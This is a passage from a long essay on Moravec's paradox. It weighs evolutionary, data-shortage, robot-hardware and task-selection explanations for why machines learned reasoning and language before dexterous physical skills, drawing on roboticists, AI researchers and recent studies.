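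Marblestone's main evidence is a 2023 study of the mouse brain, which found a disproportionate number of the distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. According to the theory, these regions are where evolution put its detailed instructions. But counting cell types doesn't show what the cells do, and Marblestone calls the theory far from validated in its details. If it is right, people inherit help with the skills their ancestors needed, as an evolutionary explanation of the paradox requires.

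### Old skills, strong selection and small differences

Erdil expects the brain to have highly refined algorithms for skills that are old and that mattered greatly for survival and reproduction. Age matters because natural selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance, which is enormously valuable to bacteria, can take hundreds of generations to spread through a laboratory population. Communication is old but fails the second condition, since an animal gains little from communicating well if the others communicate badly. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while the kind of reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent. Erdil adds that the amount of available data matters too, and so expects machines to first learn skills that evolution has refined little and for which there are far more examples than a person could see in a lifetime.

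Erdil suggests estimating how heavily evolution has refined a skill by looking at how much people differ in it. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's, but he thinks one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another for genetic reasons. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers surpass everyone else, so a task that everyone does about equally well seems easy. Erdil therefore expects machines to learn a task sooner the further the best people are ahead of the median person after the same amount of training. Few comparisons hold training equal, since people practise walking much more than algebra.

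Evidence from genetics is mixed. In theory, natural selection should use up genetic differences in traits that strongly affect reproduction, because the best variants spread until every individual has them. Wild red deer seem to fit this theory. *The Origin of Additive Genetic Variance Driven by Positive Selection* reports that genes explain none of the variation among females in lifespan or number of offspring, but much more of the variation in leg and jaw length. However, this measure, heritability, is the share of all variation that comes from genes, so it can be low simply because luck and weather add so much variation. Erdil's proxy depends on how far individuals differ from the average. Using a measure closer to that one, *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* reports the opposite pattern, with typically more genetic variation in traits tied to reproduction than in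 body shape. *Low interspecific variation and no phylogenetic signal in additive genetic variance* also cites substantial genetic variation in fitness itself across 19 wild populations of birds and mammals. The number of offspring depends on everything an animal does, so it's a poor stand-in for a single skill like walking. Still, these results mean that small differences between people are not a reliable sign of strong past selection.

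### The 2024 forecasts in 2026

In December 2024 Erdil expected AI to take over four kinds of work relatively early, at least in part: the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs neither physical skill nor a human artist, and parts of senior management. He expected mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to keep their jobs longer. He left teachers and pharmacists out of this second group because their jobs need little dexterity, even though they usually work in person.

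Two years later, the predicted order has held up well. AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and they write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, though engineers still direct and review much of it. They also write publishable prose. People still fix pipes and repair cars, and surgeons generally control the robots used in operations. Management is harder to judge, because Erdil expected AI to make managers more productive without replacing them, and nobody has a good measure of that.

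These successes are weaker evidence for the evolutionary explanation than they seem. By late 2024 chatbots had been popular for two years and many programmers were using AI assistants, so anyone who extended the trend would have produced much the same list. Mathematics and code also have large written records, and computers can check much of the work, which could explain the order of progress without evolution. Management would be a better test, since Erdil expects good data on it to be scarce. If AI learns to run companies before it learns to fix pipes, with little data on either, that order would support the evolutionary explanation, because the supply of data would not predict it.

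Erdil was less optimistic about mathematics in the 2025 interview with Patel, saying he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical concept that even slightly interested a mathematician. Models have since proved old conjectures, which is not the same as producing new concepts but goes well beyond what he described. His theory predicted the quick progress in mathematics better than his impressions of the models did.

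### Vision and walking

Erdil's conditions imply that machines should have learned to see late, because vertebrates have had eyes for about 500 million years and failing to notice a predator is often fatal. Yet machines learned to recognise objects within a few years of the 2012 breakthrough. Narayanan notes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox and no longer do.

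Erdil can reply that data made up for the weaker algorithms, since image programs trained on more labelled photographs than any child sees. Another reply is that engineers borrowed one of evolution's methods. The networks behind the 2012 advance apply the same small detector at every position in a picture, so they can recognise a cat wherever it appears. Zador notes that their inventors drew partly on studies of how cells in the visual system respond to small patches of the scene. Later networks dropped much of this built-in structure and did at least as well when trained on enough images, so the borrowed design reduced the need for data but was not essential. Vision also involves more than naming objects, and programs remain worse at judging how things fit together in space.

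Comparing walking with tool use raises a different problem. Animals have walked on land for more than 300 million years, and even upright walking is older than the oldest known stone tools, which date from about three million years ago. Yet robots learned to walk first, and they still struggle with tools. If older skills were harder for machines, robots should have learned to use tools first.

Walking is older than grasping, even though primates were grasping branches long before anyone made a tool, so evolutionary age alone doesn't explain why robots learned to walk first. A better explanation is that robots can easily practise walking in simulation, where the ground is easier to model than a hand full of small slippery objects. This is probably right, but it relies on data, and evolutionary age adds nothing to it. Another possibility, from Erdil's article, is that evolution reached a nearly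 optimal way of walking long ago. He points out that more time helps natural selection only if a better design exists, so hundreds of millions of extra years may have added little difficulty for engineers.

Zador's view of innate skill suggests a reason to expect machines to walk before they can use tools. A colt can walk within hours, so most of what it needs must fit into its genome, and a skill that can be specified so briefly may be relatively easy for a small program to learn. Using tools takes children years of practice with thousands of different objects. A short specification can still be hard to find, but among physical skills, evolutionary age seems to predict difficulty poorly.

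Narayanan doubts the evolutionary story, and suspects that AI researchers tend to invent explanations about brains without training in neuroscience or evolutionary biology. But the neuroscientist Zador quotes Moravec's passage with approval, so this objection doesn't apply to everyone who accepts the evolutionary story. Narayanan also points out that the reasoning programs Moravec admired, such as the one that planned Shakey's movements, worked only in closed worlds with complete rules. Reasoning about open-ended problems needs common sense, and Narayanan suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities underneath it.

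Moravec had made a similar assumption when he said that reasoning works only because sensorimotor knowledge supports it. Zador made it too in 2019, when he proposed that AI should first match a mouse, after which human intelligence might be a small step. Language models have since learned to converse, program and prove theorems without first matching a mouse's abilities. They may have absorbed some sensorimotor knowledge from text, because people write about everyday objects such as cups and tables.

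### Whether machines can erase the lead

If evolution did provide better algorithms, the genome argument gives no reason to think the advantage is permanent. It implies that whatever a person inherits fits into less than a gigabyte. Sutskever regards human learning as proof that a better method exists, and thinks engineers can probably find it.

Repeating evolution's search in full would take a vast amount of compute. Zador writes of countless quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. If just one quadrillion (10^15) individuals each used a billionth of the compute in Besiroglu's estimate for a human, the total would be 10^30 operations, ten thousand times Kaplan's ceiling.

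But engineers don't have to search blindly. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) proposes training successive generations of simulated agents, each of which inherits only a small genome, and improving them with gradients. A gradient shows which way to adjust each number to reduce the error, so researchers would not have to wait for a lucky mutation. Moravec calculated that the largest nervous systems had doubled in mass about every 15 million years, while the power of new personal computers was doubling every year, and concluded that machines were developing some ten million times as fast.

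Computing power can also make up for a worse algorithm when enough examples exist, as it did for language. Doing the same for movement would require simulators good enough to supply the missing practice. Erdil claims only that AI will learn to do other work before plumbing, not that plumbers' jobs will always be safe. The human advantage that might last longest is needing less practice to learn a new skill. A person may manage an unfamiliar tool after a few attempts, and a robot that needed ten thousand could end up just as good. The extra attempts may matter little to a manufacturer that trains one robot and copies the result to all the others, but they would matter a great deal for a household robot facing an odd-shaped jar it has never seen.

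## The case that physical skill lacks data and is limited by the body

Language models learn less efficiently than people do, but they had trillions of words to learn from. Robots have no comparable body of data on movement. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that trains general-purpose models for robots, thinks this shortage largely explains Moravec's paradox. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) accepts that evolution tuned people for handling objects, but argues that this matters because the resulting skills run without conscious attention. People therefore cannot describe them well enough to program them into a machine or to leave a written record for it to learn from.

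### Skills that nobody writes down

The web contains millions of worked equations, computer programs and captioned photographs, but almost nothing about how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because people already know how and can't put it into words. Physical Intelligence compares a written description of such a movement to written instructions for playing the violin, which give a student little more than a starting point for practice. Written instructions help a robot even less, because one like "pick up the knife" assumes a skill the robot lacks.

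The company tested its reading of the paradox on chores that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed as a challenge, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter. It collected under nine hours of demonstrations for most of the chores and used them to fine-tune two models. One, already trained on a large amount of robot data, succeeded in about half its attempts. The other, an ordinary vision-language model, failed at every chore. Training such models on text and pictures takes a great deal of compute, so compute alone did not supply what the robot needed. But comparing a model already trained on a lot of robot data with one trained on none can't show how much data is enough. That would take scaling curves for robots.

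Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests in *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025) that language models may copy the products of human thought rather than learn about the world as people do. People write text after they have looked, reasoned and drawn conclusions, so a model that learns to predict the text picks up some of their reasoning. Levine calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". A video of a street contains no such conclusions, so a model that predicts the next frame has to learn what matters in the scene on its own. Levine thinks this is why video models had not matched the results of language models.

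The theory explains why machines learned to hold a conversation before they learned to wash dishes, which Moravec's ranking did not predict. It fits recent mathematics less well, because a model that only copied human thought would not prove theorems that no human had proved. Developers went beyond copying by letting models attempt problems and rewarding answers that a computer could check. Robots can learn by trial and reward too, but a computer can check a proof in seconds, while a person has to check whether a pan is clean.

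Text still helps robots with the parts of a task other than movement. In Patel's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Levine gives the example of a sign that warns of a slippery floor. A language model can infer that someone who walks there might fall, so the robot does not have to learn this by falling. Holson makes a similar point in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* (2026). A robot model that is first trained on text and images already has the concept of a teapot and of why someone might fill it, so it only has to learn how to fill it.

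### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, another Berkeley roboticist, estimated the shortage of robot data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), an editorial in Science Robotics. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything that developers use to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported robot dataset held about one year of recordings and took a little less than a year to collect. At that pace, robots would need about 100,000 years to have as much data as ChatGPT.

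Reading speed offers a check on the larger number. A person who reads 250 words per minute gets through about 330 tokens, the word fragments that language models process:

- 330 tokens × 525,600 minutes in a year = about 173 million tokens per year
- 173 million tokens × 100,000 years = about 17 trillion tokens

Potter (2026) estimates in *How to Train Your Robot* that the largest models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens, so Goldberg's figure is about right for text alone.

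The assumption of a constant pace is much weaker. In *Combining cultures, from code to canvas* (Scallan, 2026), Goldberg said in September 2026 that robotics had 10 to 100 years of data, 1,000 to 10,000 times less than the internet offers. Potter reports that language datasets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If robot data doubled as fast, it would reach the internet's 100,000 years in five to seven years. But language datasets grew quickly because developers copied text that people had already written, while somebody has to make each robot recording from scratch.

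Robots may also need less data than language models. Yao Maoqing, an executive at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, expects that about 100 million hours would let a robot follow everyday instructions without special preparation and succeed at common tasks 70 to 80 percent of the time, according to 董, in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！* (2026). That is about 11,400 years, a ninth of Goldberg's 100,000. An eighteen-year-old has been awake for only about 100,000 hours, a thousandth of Yao's estimate. People may inherit some of this skill, but the comparison suggests that physical skill does not necessarily require as much data as present methods use to train language models.

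### Where more data could come from

Most robot models learn from demonstrations that people give by remote control. At Physical Intelligence, operators move a pair of lightweight arms attached to their own, and software makes the robot's arms follow while a computer records the result. An hour of skilled labour yields at most an hour of recordings. According to AI Engineer (2025), a conference organiser, collection runs around the clock, and Physical Intelligence researcher Tobias Springenberg estimates that getting the data right is more than half of the work.

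The operators also have limited touch and control, according to a list by Holson that Rodney Brooks quotes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). They cannot feel forces at the robot's wrists or what its fingers touch, and can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them. Holson guessed from videos that the robots were precise to between one and three centimetres. That is enough for folding towels, but a robot that imitates its operator will seldom do better than the operator.

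Videos of people are far more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. In August 2026 the American company Figure announced Index, a platform that pays people to film themselves doing everyday tasks. 机器之心's *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗？* (2026) reports that users in 108 countries had uploaded more than 16 million clips in four months, and that the platform was receiving 4.9 years of footage per day. At that rate, Figure would collect Yao's 11,400 years in a little over six years and Goldberg's 100,000 years in 56. Figure has paid contributors $15 million, less than a dollar per clip.

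These clips show what a hand did, but not the motor commands that would make a robot do the same. Goldberg calls recovering precise finger movements from 2D video a grand challenge that nobody is likely to solve soon. Video also leaves out force, so a hand holding an egg looks much the same whether the egg is secure or about to slip. 机器之心's article, which draws on an interview with Levine, suggests that a model with enough real robot data might become better at learning from other sources. If so, a modest amount of robot data could make a large amount of video useful.

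In the essay *Sporks of AGI*, Levine argues that simulation, human video and hand-held grippers can supplement data from real robots but cannot replace it. Researchers have to decide in advance how the substitute corresponds to a real robot, for example which human finger stands for which part of a gripper. Better models are also better at distinguishing substitute data from real data, so less of what they learn from the substitute carries over. Researchers can hide the difference from the model, but this also hides information it could have used. One reader objected that a tennis player can get quite good through drills before facing strong opponents, and that the useful question is how much real data a robot needs. Another thought simulators might improve faster than models' ability to distinguish them from reality. Levine replied that many readers had found the essay either obviously right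 or obviously wrong, in about equal numbers.

A computer can simulate thousands of robots at once, and this works well for walking, flying and backflips. Handling objects is harder to simulate, because the result depends on where edges and surfaces touch, how they deform, and how friction varies with microscopic roughness. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Contact also causes sudden changes, which are a problem for methods that learn by making small adjustments, because these work best when small changes in movement cause small changes in outcome. The force between a finger and a cup is zero until they meet and then jumps, and a firmly held cup can suddenly start to slide. Michael Posa, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, calls predicting contact "the critical roadblock" in *Physical Learning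 for Robotics*. Posa's project would build the mathematics of these sudden changes into the model, so that robots could learn from a fraction of today's data.

Goldberg prefers to get data from robots that already do paid work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has sorted over 100 million packages and gathered 22 years of robot data in four years. Its robots combine learned models with what Goldberg calls good old-fashioned engineering, meaning explicit geometry and physics that engineers can test piece by piece. This combination made them reliable enough to sell before the learned models could work alone, and human operators step in when a package falls. Each improvement makes the robots more useful, so customers buy more of them and the company gets more data.

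Robots good enough to work in many different places do not exist yet, so nobody can collect data from them. Working robots collect data only from the jobs they do, and Ambi's 22 years of data come to about seven seconds for each of 100 million packages. Ambi used its sorting data to develop machines that stack packages, but moving to a kitchen is a bigger step. Levine expects household robots to start with narrow tasks too, and thinks they have an advantage over driverless cars because most mistakes at home can be corrected. A robot that folds a T-shirt badly can see the result and fold it again. Yao is more cautious and notes that one failure can destroy a part or a whole machine.

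### Seventeen thousand sensors

Brooks thinks most humanoid-robot companies are collecting the wrong data, and that more of it will not help. He starts with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she repeats the task after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She can still see her hand and feel the forces in her muscles, but she fumbles, fails to pick up a fallen match, and takes four times as long.

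The smooth skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. The four types differ in how large an area they cover and whether they respond mainly to changes or also to steady pressure. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Muscles and tendons add information about stretch and force.

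According to Brooks, speech recognition, image labelling and language models all succeeded partly because engineers had worked out how to prepare the input. Speech programs use methods from telephone engineering that split sound into short frames and frequency bands. Image networks use ideas from animal vision. Language models work on tokens, which depend on the ancient invention of writing. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back to someone else.

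The argument about preparation is weaker than the one about recording. Image networks eventually worked without most of that borrowed design, so a touch model with enough data might not need careful preparation either. But those networks learned from camera images, and no instrument records touch as well and as cheaply as a camera records images. A group at MIT has built a glove with a robot hand fixed in front of it. The operator's finger movements drive the robot's fingers, and sensors in the robot hand record contact. Brooks considers this a step in the right direction but still far from capturing everything a person feels.

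Robot hands are also a problem. Two flat fingers that open and close have been the standard design since the mid-1960s, and the German company Schunk sells over 1,000 varieties. Brooks reports that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, adds that some robot hands now have up to 27 separate directions of movement, slightly more than a human hand, and that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into one fingertip. None of those sensors can withstand heavy use, and no robot hand combines flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability as a human hand does. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployable robot hands will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots to customers whom others are trying to interest in humanoids, so he has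 a commercial stake in the question.

### Peanut butter without touch

Holson works with Brooks and shared his pessimism. He designed his chores in September 2025 partly to require abilities that existing robots lacked, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months. When Holson visited the company, he learned that its robots had no force sensors, which he had thought were necessary for inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do.

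The robots get some information about force from cameras. A camera on the wrist shows the rubber on the fingers bending when they squeeze something. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife flexing and the bread flattening. The model learns from hundreds of demonstrations how these images go with the right movements, so nobody has to program the connection.

This counts strongly against the claim that robots cannot do fine work without touch, but less against Brooks's broader argument, because a camera can judge force only where something visibly bends. It is no help when a hand feels for keys in a pocket or reaches behind a pipe, and little help when two hard surfaces press together. The woman with numb fingertips also lit her match in the end, but losing touch made her slower and clumsier. Robots that work slowly and succeed about half the time are in a similar position.

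Karol Hausman and Springenberg of Physical Intelligence go further in *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital. They believe a lack of intelligence, not of good hardware, has held robotics back. Remote control can test this. If a person can steer a robot through a chore, the robot's body is good enough for that chore and only the program is missing. Every successful demonstration passes this test, so the company is right about keys, socks and peanut butter.

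In the same set of chores, the robot's body also limited what it could do. It could not turn a dress shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. It could not peel an orange with its gripper, and succeeded only when the researchers broke the rules by giving it a tool. Training could not have made the gripper narrower, though the company expects its next version to fit the sleeve.

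### A falling cup does not wait

A computer proving a theorem can try a thousand proofs, check them all and keep one that works, but a robot reaching for a falling cup gets one attempt and has to act within a fraction of a second. If the robot has a tenth of a second to choose its next movement, a theorem prover running for an hour on the same chip can do 36,000 times as much calculation.

Engineers deal with this partly by planning short stretches of movement in advance. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, released in 2024, has about 3 billion weights and produces up to a second of movement at a time, as a list of up to fifty commands. The robot carries out part of the list and then calculates a new one. Each calculation takes about 73 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, the gaming card that nearly reaches Moravec's target for the whole brain.

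Figure's Helix system, introduced in 2025, divides the work between two networks. A vision-language model with 7 billion weights interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times per second. A smaller network, with 80 million weights, adjusts the joints 200 times per second. In the four tenths of a second that a glass takes to fall from a table, the large network can run about three times and the small one about eighty. The robot therefore has to rely on the network less capable of reasoning for its fastest reactions.

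A lack of onboard computing is not the main obstacle, at least by Moravec's estimates. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in 2025, performs up to about 2,000 trillion operations per second on no more than 130 watts. That is twenty times Moravec's figure for the brain, although the count is for very low-precision arithmetic, and memory limits how much of that speed a model can use. Robots don't have to carry the computer either. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes models that the company offers to customers and runs in its own data centres. Sending images to a data centre and waiting for commands adds a delay, which hardly matters for folding a shirt but could matter for catching a glass.

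People take about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, so a person who catches a falling glass has either started to move almost at once or guessed that it was about to fall. Soft fingertips absorb small errors without any calculation. A robot is also limited by its body. If its hand is half a metre from the glass with three tenths of a second left, the hand has to accelerate faster than the falling glass, and a motor strong enough for that could hurt someone nearby.

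Most chores don't require fast reactions. Plates stay in the sink and shirts stay in the basket, so a robot could plan for a minute before it moves. The real-time argument is strongest for walking, driving and catching, and for handling floppy or slippery things that shift in the hand. It explains little about why robots are bad at tidying a table.

### What more computing power could remove

Computing power helps most with simulation. A simulator of soft objects divides them into small cells and calculates the forces between neighbouring cells in short time steps. Making the cells ten times smaller in every direction produces 1,000 times as many, and the time steps usually have to be ten times shorter as well, so the work grows about 10,000-fold. Enough chips can handle that. But simulating a particular wet plate also requires a measurement of how slippery it is, which a finer grid cannot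 provide.

Researchers can get around some of this ignorance by varying friction, weight and size at random in simulation, so that a real object is just one more variation. In 2019 OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Even after about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the real hand dropped the cube most of the time and completed the hardest scrambles in about one attempt in five. Simulators and training methods have improved since then, and Kyle Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robots will follow the path of language models, first imitating on a large scale and then practising by trial and reward in simulations based on real scenes.

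Researchers can also use more compute to train larger models on human video, and those models may track fingers better. But they cannot recover a force that left no visible trace. To capture those forces, researchers need recordings from hands with sensors.

Practice in the real world takes time, but many robots can practise at once. If 10,000 robots each worked twenty hours a day, they would collect Yao's 100 million hours in 500 days. With 100 robots it would take about 137 years. The limit is mostly the cost of robots and of the people who look after them, and companies can overcome it by spending more if the robots do useful work meanwhile. Getting enough variety in the data is harder. Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock can still make the robot fail, and that each step towards coping with such changes seems to take about ten times as much data.

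Better robot hands depend on materials and manufacturing. Compute can help engineers compare designs, but they still have to build a fingertip full of sensors and wash thousands of dirty pans with it to find out whether it survives the hot water and grit. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks estimates that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. He expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040. These estimates may be too long, since his colleague Holson's forecasts failed within months, but Holson was forecasting what programs could learn to do with existing grippers, not the development of new hands.

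## The case that the pattern came from the choice of tasks

Arvind Narayanan doubts that the pattern others explain by computing power, evolution or a shortage of data exists. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), he points out that nobody has tested the popular claim that tasks hard for people are easy for machines and vice versa. To test it, researchers would have to rate how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, then plot one rating against the other. They usually list examples instead. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dual Paradoxes* (2025), the section on testing the paradox is a list of examples that includes plumbing, delicate surgery and competitive sport. Surgery takes people years to learn, so it is hard for both people and machines and doesn't illustrate the paradox.

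Narayanan sorts tasks into four groups:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Measuring how bright a picture is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

He argues that AI researchers are interested in only two of the four groups. Every day, programmers solve thousands of tasks like measuring brightness, and nobody remarks on it. Tasks like predicting stock prices are so hard that hardly anyone makes progress, so they also get little attention. Soccer interests researchers because people can play it and machines cannot yet play it well, and web search interests them because it makes people more productive. Anyone who draws examples only from these two groups will conclude that machines are good at whatever people are bad at.

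*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, a post on LessWrong, attributes the pattern to memory, not research interests. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Few people remember that computers and children can both add single digits, because it surprises nobody. The post concludes that how hard a task is for people has little or no correlation with how hard it is for machines.

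### A hundred invented tasks

A small example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each with a difficulty score from 1 to 10 for people and another for machines, and every combination of scores occurs exactly once. The correlation between the two scores is then zero, so knowing how hard a task is for people doesn't help predict how hard it is for machines.

Count scores of 1 to 5 as easy and 6 to 10 as hard, which puts 25 tasks in each of the four groups. Now delete the 25 tasks that are easy for both and the 25 that are hard for both. Among the 50 that remain, the average score is still 5.5 for people and 5.5 for machines. But the tasks that are easy for people average 3 for people and 8 for machines, and the others average 8 and 3. The correlation is the covariance, which measures how the two scores vary together, divided by the variance, which measures how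 widely each score is spread:

- Covariance: (3 − 5.5) × (8 − 5.5) = −6.25, and the same for the other group
- Variance of each score: 8.25
- Correlation: −6.25 ÷ 8.25 = −0.76

Deleting the uninteresting tasks creates a strong negative correlation that the full set of tasks didn't have. The correlation would still be about −0.5 if researchers kept a fifth of the uninteresting tasks. It would still be −0.52 if people and machines agreed perfectly about which tasks were harder within each remaining group.

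The example shows that the choice of tasks could produce the pattern, but Narayanan has not rated a sample of tasks either, so his claim that the paradox predicts nothing is also untested. What would count as a fair sample is unclear. "Add 2 and 3" and "add 2 and 4" could be one task or two, and counting every sum separately would add millions of tasks that are easy for both people and machines. The correlation across all possible tasks therefore depends on how we divide them up.

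Selection certainly affects the tests that researchers use to measure AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes GAIA, a set of questions designed to be simple for people and hard for AI. At its release in 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plug-in tools scored 15%. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. According to the University of Sydney (2026), its organisers rejected any question that a leading model could already answer, which removed every question that was hard for people and easy for machines. The paradox would therefore seem obvious to someone who knew only GAIA, but the exam alone would suggest that people and machines struggle with the same things.

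### Closed and open domains

Narayanan thinks the distinction between closed and open domains matters more. In a closed domain, such as chess, a complete set of rules determines what can happen, whereas in an open domain, such as law or medicine, almost any fact about the world may be relevant. He cites, among other examples, IBM's Watson, which excelled in narrow demonstrations but failed in real settings that differed from its training. He thinks it is a mistake to call reasoning easy for AI, because open-ended reasoning depends on common sense, which believers in the paradox themselves consider hard for machines.

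He suggests two limits on open-ended reasoning that have nothing to do with biology. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one, but nobody can tell a program at that speed which of its million legal arguments are good. In medicine, a program can't use reasoning to supply knowledge that doctors and researchers have yet to discover.

There is some evidence for the point about law. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge what AI models produced on thousands of written tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation does. Legal work had the lowest success rate of any job family, at 49.8%, and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 69.0%. The comparison covers only tasks with a substantial written part, so it doesn't show that AI can do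 physical repairs. Lawyers may also judge AI's work more strictly than mechanics do.

Common sense is harder to assess. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) lists using common sense to reason about the world among the things current models still have difficulty with. Recent mathematical proofs fit Narayanan's distinction, because a computer can check every step, but AI's growing share of research at leading laboratories fits it less well.

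Formal and embodied tasks can each fall in either closed or open domains. Welding in a car factory is physical, but engineers have arranged the factory so that little unexpected happens. Advising a legal client requires no dexterity, but the client may bring any problem. Moravec's paradox suggests that machines would advise clients before they could weld, whereas Narayanan's distinction suggests the reverse, and robots were already welding in the 1980s.

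Conversation counts against Narayanan's view. It is one of the most open-ended tasks, yet machines learned it before they learned to load a dishwasher, which involves far fewer kinds of situation. The amount of text available for training explains this better than the openness of the task does.

The two distinctions sort most examples the same way, because the physical world is usually open. A reader of AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that published Narayanan's essay, made this point in terms of information. Four bits can record what is on each of a chessboard's 64 squares, so 32 bytes describe the whole position, but no practical amount of storage would fully describe a flower.

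### Classes, pairs and money

The same reader thought Narayanan had missed the point, and another replied that the claim was never meant to be exhaustive. Moravec compared checkers and intelligence tests with perception and mobility, and his sentence doesn't mention stock prices. Erdil agrees that difficulty for people correlates at best weakly with difficulty for AI, but he reserves the name Moravec's paradox for the narrower observation that formal reasoning was easier for machines than perception and movement. Narayanan's argument works well against Pinker's slogan about hard problems and easy problems, but much less well against Moravec's original sentence. Still, Moravec also chose his examples, and would have had a weaker case if he had compared legal advice with welding.

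History gives another reason to doubt that task selection created the whole pattern. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes the assumption that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard" as a fallacy that has influenced AI since its beginning. Most early work dealt with reasoning about input that a person had already perceived, as if perception were easy. Researchers who believed this learned that machines were bad at vision and grasping only after choosing to work on them, so that difficulty was not why they chose them.

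Comparing two tasks within the same activity avoids much of the selection problem. Narayanan himself observes that in building a robot to beat grandmasters, working out the moves is easy and physically making them is hard. A game of chess requires both, so the physical task wasn't chosen for the comparison because robots failed at it. Similarly, Shakey had to find a block and plan how to reach it, and finding it was the slow part.

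But somebody still has to choose the pairs. In a car factory, a robot makes the weld while people work out why the production line has stopped, which is the opposite of the chess example. A fairer comparison would include every step of a random sample of jobs. The chess comparison also depends on how hard the physical half is. If engineers fix the board in place and standardise the pieces, moving the pieces becomes nearly a closed task.

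Another reply is that biased attention can't explain why robots lag, because investors and researchers have hardly neglected them. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* counts about $27.6 billion of venture capital for robotics companies in 2025, across 1,009 deals. Newman nevertheless finds that progress in physical AI remains mostly confined to test facilities and demonstration videos, and that the public has no robot equivalent of ChatGPT to try. *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, puts the success rate of robots on household tasks at 12%. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 household activities, which runs in simulation rather than on physical robots.

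Robotics may still be underfunded relative to language. Robots and Startups' *Apptronik closes $935 Million Series A* cites an estimate that developers of language models received 41% of more than $200 billion in AI venture funding, or at least $82 billion. That is about three times the robotics figure, though the two estimates come from different firms. A magazine article quoted in the forum thread *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* attributes part of robotics' lag to this funding gap.

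The reply about money also doesn't contradict what Narayanan wrote. He counts soccer among the tasks that are easy for people and currently hard for machines. But he calls it "false comfort" to assume that robotics will therefore improve slowly, since a breakthrough could come at any time. He is arguing about whether such examples add up to a general rule, and the lag in robotics needs an explanation either way.

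### Studies that measured both kinds of difficulty

Several studies have since compared difficulty for people with difficulty for machines, though most did not set out to test the paradox. Within a single kind of task, they tend to find weak or moderate agreement. *RIDE* (2025) tested 35 models on 2,000 competition mathematics problems, grouped by how hard people had rated them. The correlation between the rating and the models' accuracy was −0.52, so problems that people found harder were usually harder for models too. Agreement was weaker for individual problems, with a correlation of 0.34 between the human rating and a difficulty score calculated from the models' answers. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports little or no correlation on most sets of exam questions.

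People's and models' scores can also agree across different tasks if the tasks are all fairly similar. In *HUME* (2025), which covers 19 combinations of text task and language, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.52. Pinker's slogan would not lead us to expect this.

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, provide the clearest evidence of a reversal between kinds of task. They gave 100 puzzles to 104 American adults and to three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. There were 20 puzzles of each of five kinds:

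- making 24 from four numbers
- finding the shortest path through a maze
- placing rooks on a chessboard so that none attacks another
- finding a square in the game Minesweeper that must be safe, or must hold a mine
- finding a legal place for a digit in a sudoku

People solved about 90% of the puzzles and the models almost all of them, so the researchers measured effort instead of success. For people, they used the median time to a correct answer. For models, they used the number of reasoning tokens the model produced before answering.

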